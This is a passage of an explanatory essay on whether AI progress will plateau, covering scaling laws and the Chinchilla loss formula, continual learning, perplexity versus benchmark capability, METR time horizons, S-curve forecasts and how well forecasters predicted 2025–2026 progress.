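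Byrnes's reason is that the ideas build on each other. You can't understand eigenvectors until you understand matrix multiplication, and you can't understand that until you know what a matrix is. For each token it produces, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, and a later layer can't send anything back to an earlier one. If the chain of new ideas is longer than the layers can handle, Byrnes argues, the model can't reach the end of it. To produce the next token, the model processes the books again with the same parameters, whereas a student who had spent two months on them would have changed and would find the first chapter easy.

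### Notes, long contexts and further training

One reader objected that a model can write down what it has worked out. If it writes a good explanation of matrices, its early layers can absorb that explanation and leave the later layers free to work on eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations it can use well. Byrnes replied that such notes would only add more textbook material, and that the books already contain good explanations.

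A model's written notes lose much of the information in the internal activity that produced them. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the activity behind that choice consists of thousands of numbers. But a model can write many tokens, and people also teach linear algebra in words. The disagreement is about whether a written explanation can make an idea easy enough for a model to use when its weights are fixed, and nobody has run the experiment that would settle it.

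Results from 2026 show that frozen models can learn more this way than Byrnes's argument might suggest. The models worked out most of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games by carrying forward notes or earlier reasoning. But these games are much shallower than linear algebra, so the results don't refute his prediction.

What a model learns in context also disappears when the conversation ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to amnesia. Saved notes can survive, but the model has to find and reread them each time. A lasting change to how it processes information requires changing its parameters.

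Training a network on new material tends to damage what it has already learned. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then trained it on them. Its score on questions about the passage, asked without the text, rose from 33% to 47%. But as they trained it on more passages, its scores on the earlier ones fell. A common remedy is to mix in old material, as the Princeton networks did every night.

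Another of Byrnes's readers pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in February 2026. LoRA is a method for changing a model with little computation by training a small add-on. To correct a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or about 17 million, engineers might train two strips of 4,096 by 8, or about 66,000 numbers in total, and multiply them together. Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network to write the add-on immediately after reading a document, by predicting what thousands of training steps would have produced. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as real continual learning. He wants a system that can keep building new concepts on ones it has just formed, which is much more than storing a document.

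Byrnes seems right that imitation alone won't produce continual learning of this kind. He deliberately left open whether developers can add it by other means. The reader who defended the use of notes also suggested that AI may not need much continual learning to do AI research, because pretraining already supplies most of the concepts.

### A higher cost or a ceiling?

AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. Someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. The program needed about 45 times as many games, but its low data efficiency did not stop it from becoming far stronger than any person.

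Waymo's 20 million miles equal the practice of about 13,000 learner drivers, but the same software can be copied to every car in the fleet. If the fleet exceeds 13,000 cars, Waymo will have used fewer miles of road practice per car than a teenager needs.

This works where developers can pay for more experience, as they can in games, simulations and problems with automatic checks. Elsewhere, a shortage of experience can limit what models learn. Suppose a person could learn to judge which new medicines will prove disappointing after following ten of them, and a model needed a thousand. American regulators approve around fifty new drugs a year, so the model would have to wait twenty years, and more computing power wouldn't shorten the wait. Much skilled work has the same problem on a smaller scale. A new employee learns a firm's habits from a few weeks of corrections, but the firm can't supply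 the million corrections a model might need.

A model brings earlier training to such work, just as the teenager brings earlier experience to driving. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than a typical person to learn ARC's games, after training on far more text than anyone could read. Pretraining may be wasteful and still produce a system that learns some new things quickly. If so, Sutskever's criticism applies mainly where the earlier training doesn't help, and it is hard to predict how much valuable work that includes.

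Even if today's methods have a ceiling, Demski's point that models can help fix their own flaws may also apply to learning. Evolution is a very inefficient learning process, but over hundreds of millions of years of animal lives it produced a brain that can learn a word from a few examples.

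## What do scaling laws say about a ceiling?

Developers have paid for enormous amounts of training partly because they could estimate the results in advance. They base these estimates on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's loss falls as its size, training data or computation grows. Optimists point out that the loss has kept falling for years, while sceptics point out that each further reduction costs far more than the last.

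### How to calculate the loss

To measure a model's loss, researchers test it on text that it didn't see in training. For each token, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, 10% gives 2.30, and 1% gives 4.61. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that OpenAI calls the same number log-perplexity. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

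### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted a single formula to the results. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, a model they built to test their conclusions:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, at rates that depend on a and b. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text.

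Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that these constants fit the data poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table uses the corrected constants for a model the size of Chinchilla and for one with ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

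| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^a | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| B/D^b | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Loss | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |
| Loss with the original constants | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computation, about 6 × 10²⁵ operations rather than 6 × 10²³. It typically assigns the right token a probability of 15.2%, compared with 13.9% for the smaller model.

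Model size and the amount of training text have to grow together. By the same formula, an infinitely large model trained on the original 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly higher than that of the model ten times larger trained on ten times as much text. So if developers ran out of text, the formula would imply a limit on how far this method could lower the loss.

### What the constant E measures

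On a written record of fair coin flips, the best possible predictor gives heads and tails 50% each and has a loss of 0.69, which greater intelligence wouldn't lower. Ordinary text is also partly unpredictable. For example, a reader can't know which name a novelist will pick for a new character. E is an estimate of this unpredictability in a collection of text.

E therefore depends on the text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models have reached losses below 0.8, less than half of Chinchilla's E. OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, which is much more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses don't mean the models have beaten the limit.

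Researchers don't know E precisely either. Besiroglu's correction raised it by about 0.13, which is more than the 0.09 improvement that the larger model in the table got from a hundredfold increase in computation. The fit also can't separate the loss due to true randomness from any other loss that more parameters and text don't remove. If transformers couldn't learn some pattern at any scale, E would include the loss from missing it. The value of E therefore can't show whether such a pattern exists.

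A model with a loss close to E can also still have large gaps in ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on real mathematical insight. A model that raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 1% to 90% has become a far better mathematician, but its average loss falls by only ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

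### Sudden skills and a smooth curve

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a smooth fall in loss comes from a network learning separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, rather than improving gradually at everything. In their model, the network has each quantum completely or not at all, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

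Suppose that predicting any token takes exactly one skill. Half of all tokens need the most common skill, a sixth need the next, a twelfth need the third, and a share of 1/(k × (k + 1)) need the kth. A network with the first 9 skills fails on 1/10 of tokens, one with 99 fails on 1/100, and one with 999 fails on 1/1,000. The failure rate falls along a smooth curve even though the network gains each skill all at once, because fewer tokens need each new skill than the last. If a network's size limits how many skills it can hold, this produces a term like A/N^a, with an exponent of about 1 in this example. Real language models improve more slowly, so to match them, the usefulness of the skills has to decline more gradually.

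Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on small artificial puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. In the real language models they studied, the loss dropped suddenly on some tokens and gradually on others, so the idea may be only partly right about language.

This arithmetic is the same whatever the skills are. One might be the carrying rule for addition, and another might be the habit of writing "Paris" after "the capital of France is". A growing collection of shortcuts can also produce a smooth curve. For example, each extra column that the five-column shortcut for addition checks cuts its error rate by more than 90%. A network that checked more columns as it grew would improve steadily without ever learning the rule. Another network might learn the rule all at once,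 but nobody would notice the jump in a loss averaged over thousands of other tasks.

Researchers also usually measure loss on new text from the same kinds of sources as the training text, where a shortcut that worked in training still works. To find out which kind of skill a network has learned, they have to examine its internals or change its task.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Scaling laws have small exponents, so each improvement takes a large increase in computation. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that scaling laws look much less impressive once you read the numbers on the axes. OpenAI used about 70 times as much computation for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. In the scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. Ord notes that computer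 scientists normally take such steep resource requirements as a sign that a method relies on brute force. He concludes that AI has improved quickly over time but very slowly relative to the resources it has used.

The figure of a million makes scaling look worse than it is. The 2020 law has no term for unpredictable text, so the loss to be halved includes a part, E, that no model could remove. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, each halving of the loss above E takes about 7 times as many parameters and 7 times as much text, or roughly 50 times the computation, which is still a very large increase. Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make the picture worse, because the computation needed rises even faster than in the 2020 law. But if developers balance model size and text well, all of that extra steepness in the formula comes from E.

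The usual reply is that the supply of computation has grown fast enough to meet this demand. Ord himself cites Epoch's estimates that the computation used for training grew fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to a third. Together these amount to a twelvefold increase in effective computation each year, so a fiftyfold increase takes about a year and a half. Cheaper chips account for part of the growth in computation, but much of the rest comes from larger budgets, and no company can keep quadrupling its data centres every year.

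Ord also concedes a point that matters more for the question of a ceiling, which is that a small gain in accuracy can help a great deal in a long task such as the Tower of Hanoi, where one wrong move spoils the whole solution. So even if extra compute reduces loss only slightly, it can substantially increase the number of long tasks a model completes.

### Better methods for the same computation

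A scaling law describes one method of training, and developers keep changing the method. Some changes alter the shape of the scaling curve. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, so that extra computation improves performance more than it did before. Ord grants that methods change, but he overlooks such cases when he argues that better algorithms only reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance and leave the curve just as steep.

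Better data has helped as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the best public methods and the best public text from different years between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. The results probably understate the value of better designs and methods, because the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, about a two-millionth of GPT-4's total. Patel and Han think the main contribution of those improvements was to make very large runs possible.

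Anthropic has since published evidence from the largest models. After OpenAI published its models' losses, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) replied with the losses of Anthropic's models back to 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the work on the 2020 scaling law. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports him as saying that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to recent gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022, so these far more capable models used less than five times as much computation.

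The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a reader replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The figure also covers only the training of the finished model, not the computation Anthropic uses for experiments and for generating training data. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Even so, the figures weaken any forecast, based on one scaling curve, that progress must stop because budgets can't grow a millionfold.

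### Running out of text

The larger model in the worked example needs 14 trillion tokens, about 50 to 70 percent of the 20 to 30 trillion that LeCun estimates for all public text on the internet. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI gave a higher estimate of about 300 trillion usable tokens. They expected developers to use all of them between 2026 and 2032.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text, but that many more add little. Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. Patel and Han didn't test whether synthetic data can replace new human text, but they call it a crucial question because filtering a fixed stock of text can help only so much. They have no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fail. Laboratories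 use it widely but publish very little about how well it works.

### Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

Developers can also use more computation after pretraining, either by doing more reinforcement learning or by letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with about a hundred times as much reasoning, and from roughly 33% to 66% with about a hundred times as much reinforcement learning.

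Each further gain from longer reasoning requires multiplying the computation again, so Ord's complaint applies here too. OpenAI's o3 needed 172 times as much computation to roughly halve its errors on the first ARC-AGI test. Someone also has to pay for longer reasoning every time the model answers a question, whereas a company pays for training once.

Scaling up reinforcement learning at first added little to the total computation used in training because it started so small. If it takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times larger. Companies don't publish how much computation they now use for each, so outsiders can't tell how much further reinforcement learning can grow before it adds substantially to the total. Longer reasoning was still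 improving results in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra did far better on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 at higher effort settings.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's losses

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should track progress by how well their base models predict text, and publishes the prediction loss of OpenAI's own models. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has been falling by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times as fast as before.

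This counts against reading the flat years as a sign of a ceiling, but it doesn't show that pretraining has entered a permanently faster phase. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research and spare computing power all at once. Anthropic's figures support that explanation, because they show nothing like a sevenfold acceleration. On Anthropic's own test text, the loss of its released models fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, and then to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2 later that year. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it.

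### What perplexity misses

Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect what later training adds. The table uses figures reported by 机器之心 to compare perplexity with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
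| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four models at predicting text, but o3 is much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the gap between GPT-4o and o3 largely to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet improved in the same way, from 130 to 140.5 over three versions with the same loss.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse than it is, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining, without making the product less useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the text, but it could still be extremely capable.

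Ivanov also estimated how much recent progress perplexity doesn't capture, using 19 reasoning models with public parameters released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models that predicted text equally well, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year. Scores for the best reasoning models with public parameters rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (with a margin of error from 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. If that also holds for the leading companies, AI would keep improving at about half its present speed if pretraining halted. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially if companies could no longer improve their base models and had to rely on later training alone.

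## Has progress slowed, as forecasts of a plateau said it would?

Since 2022, several critics have said that AI progress was already flattening or soon would, and we can compare those forecasts with what happened. A failed forecast counts against the forecaster's reasons for placing a ceiling on progress where they did, though there may still be a higher one.

### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus made the best-known early forecast of a plateau in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and were perhaps approaching a point of diminishing returns. Research on models larger than GPT-3 had found that they were more fluent, but that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He added that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that predicting words was not the same as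 comprehension.

The essay opens with a forecast that had erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years. Marcus noted that by 2022 it had not replaced any radiologists.

Three months later, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that symbols and rules will have to be part of the answer at 80%. He accepted that language models had at least a little room left to improve. He also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10, built like GPT-3 but bigger, could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

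The words "may" and "perhaps" make these claims hard to score. If Marcus meant that deep learning was about to slow down, he was wrong, since GPT-4 came out a year later and progress then sped up. If he meant that a bigger GPT-3 would never reason reliably, he may have been right, because much of the later improvement in reasoning came from reinforcement learning. Nobody will test the promise about GPT-10, because no company is building that model.

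### Reports of a slowdown in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Marcus pointed out in an interview with Communications of the ACM that he had been writing about diminishing returns since 2022. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many reviewers thought it was a modest improvement for a very expensive model.

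The reports were right about pretraining at OpenAI, as its flat losses from those years confirm, but they were a poor guide to overall progress. OpenAI had already released o1-preview in September 2024, and by April 2025 its successor, o3, was far more capable than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025. *The New Yorker* asked in a headline what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. To judge whether GPT-5 was a sign of a plateau, we need to compare it with earlier models on the same scale, and a suitable scale existed by then.

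### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model about six times on every task and fits a curve:

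chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), reports that METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should succeed on about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones.

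The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each task. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new contractor could do in two hours, because its testers knew nothing about the project beforehand.

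In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5's horizon was 49% longer than the 1 hour 32 minutes of o3, released less than four months earlier. At that rate horizons would double in about six and a half months, so GPT-5 kept up with the trend even though it fell short of people's hopes.

One reader of tdo's post argued that the 25-minute figure was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. The horizon did fall short of four hours that year, but the best models reached three hours in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

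### An S-curve with its middle in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the data, which accelerates until a turning point, then slows towards a maximum. They put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

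This type of curve reaches half its maximum at the turning point. The best models released just before and after that date had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, so the curve implies a maximum between three and four hours.

The S-curve fitted the 15 models in the data well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, which the longest horizons dominate, whereas METR minimised proportional errors. A curve that is wrong by a factor of ten about GPT-2 has almost the same error in minutes, because GPT-2's horizon was only a few seconds.

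METR avoids S-curves because their early part is almost the same as exponential growth. At height h, an S-curve that will level off at K is below the matching exponential by a fraction of h/K. At a horizon of two hours, the difference is 10% if the maximum is 20 hours and 0.1% if the maximum is 2,000 hours. Horizon measurements are much too rough to tell these apart, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated maximum.

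| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Models had already passed the S-curve's maximum when the paper appeared. METR published its measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but the data Ge and colleagues used ended with a model from November. Sixteen days after the paper appeared, METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6 that was about three times the maximum.

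Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which multiplies the base model's ability by a factor for reasoning. The two follow separate S-curves, with turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, until July 2026 and then flattens. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that trend would reach only about seven hours by July 2026, so Claude Opus 4.6 was also well ahead of this forecast.

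The failed forecasts don't refute a result that Ge and colleagues proved for the second model. If capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points, it can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last curve flattens. A long exponential trend may therefore depend on a series of breakthroughs that could stop at any time. Ge and colleagues considered both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

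The measurements that refute the S-curve are rough. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end is barely above the estimate for its predecessor. For this reason, METR's Ajeya Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. She had predicted in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

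### When the tests run out

METR's interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. In May 2026 METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability, though the results were consistent with improvement roughly on trend. If horizons had stopped growing at 30 hours, these tests might not have shown it.

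Tests that are too easy can also make progress appear to plateau. Suppose a model's score on a test is 1/(1 + e^(D − C)), where C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. The table shows the scores of four models, each 3 units more capable than the last, on tests with difficulties of 0 and 6.

| Capability | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
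| 6 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 95% |

The models improved by the same amount each time, but neither test alone would show this. Scores on the easier test almost stopped rising after the second model, while scores on the harder one barely rose until the third. Mistakes in a test's answers make the problem worse, because if 5% of them are wrong, even a perfect system will seem to level off at about 95%.

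The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula of this kind to combine many benchmarks. It jointly estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

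In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. GPT-6 Astra held the record at the time, with 169. At that rate the record would have risen by a little over 2 points in the next two months, but it rose by 5 when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November.

METR also estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,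 and much of what it removed had several plausible interpretations.

An index like Epoch's can also hide a plateau. Once most of its benchmarks are too easy, the scores of the best models depend on the few that remain hard, which are mostly problems whose answers a program can check. If models kept improving at mathematics but stopped improving at judging research ideas, the index would probably keep rising.

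### Freelance projects and research judgement

The Remote Labor Index partly addresses this problem because people judge the results. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects, including video animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

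The best agent scored 2.5% on this index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score had doubled about four times in thirteen months. One more doubling would bring it close to 100%, so scores will soon flatten however fast AI improves. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, which is a large part of many freelance jobs.

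METR has found slower progress where a task depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) also called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1, but limited that claim to tasks with checkable results.

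In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI with horizons estimated from the same models' scores on Epoch's index. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A gap of this kind is consistent with METR's warnings that models do worse on messy tasks and that horizons in different fields may differ by factors of hundreds or more. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons for real work doubled every four months, a rate METR has reported for recent models on its own tasks, they would reach today's estimates in less than two years. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than that trend would predict. This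 is better evidence of slow progress than the gap is, though it covers only four months at one company.

### Who forecast best

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, checked his own and other people's forecasts from the previous 18 months. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen.

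| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

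Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most. He says he hadn't appreciated that at the low end of a test, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

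Forecasters have erred in both directions about the speed of progress, so Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated it is too broad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measures they had forecast in *AI 2027* were improving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. None of these scorecards supports a plateau.

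Marcus's record varies by claim. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. That judgement was plainly wrong. In September 2026 Marcus said that GPT-6 Astra had vindicated him because it built symbolic models of unfamiliar games. This claim is about what progress required, and it might be true even though his forecasts that progress would stall were wrong.

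He has also argued for years that AI companies are overvalued, and has compared OpenAI to WeWork, the office-rental company whose value collapsed. Rapid revenue growth counts against the idea that customers won't pay for AI, but it doesn't show that the companies are worth their price. Competition could keep profits low even if the models are extremely capable, so neither a crash nor a boom in their shares would show whether deep learning has a limit.

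### When does a curve flatten?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who dismiss AI trends because all exponentials eventually become S-curves. He agrees that they do, but points out that we can't tell from this when it will happen. For decades, United Nations forecasters have predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, but in many countries the rates have kept falling. Energy forecasters have repeatedly expected solar power's growth to slow, and it hasn't. Alexander puts the S-curve from Ge and colleagues first in his list of such mistakes.

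The list shows that people can call a plateau too early, but Alexander chose cases where they did. Processor clock speeds, by contrast, rose rapidly for decades and then stalled around 2005, so a 2004 forecast of a plateau would have been right.

He says the best way to predict a plateau is to understand what drives the trend. For people who think nobody understands AI well enough to do this, he recommends Lindy's law as a default. The rule follows from assuming that we are observing a process at a random moment in its life, so the fraction of its life already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A process that has lasted t years will last at least x more only if this fraction is at most t/(t + x), which has probability t/(t + x).

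Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, so it had lasted seven years. The chance that it continues for at least two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%. The median remaining duration is seven years.

The result depends heavily on the starting date, which Alexander admits is somewhat arbitrary. The faster trend that Epoch dates from September 2024 had lasted only about 20 months when he wrote, so the same rule gives a 55% chance that it would end within two years.

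The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask whether a trend will last when it has become impressive or has just faltered. His own example of air-speed records shows how badly the rule can fail at a turning point. When the present record was set in 1976, speeds had been rising for about 73 years, so the rule would have given only about a 1 in 74 chance that they would stop rising within a year. An engineer who knew about the heating of jet engines and the lack of customers for faster aircraft could have made a much better forecast.

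Alexander's challenge to critics is still fair. If they claim to know that AI progress will plateau before AI becomes dangerous, they should say what will cause the plateau and show that they have considered data-centre growth and algorithmic improvements. If they claim that nobody can know, they have no reason to expect a plateau soon.

### How long would a new paradigm take?

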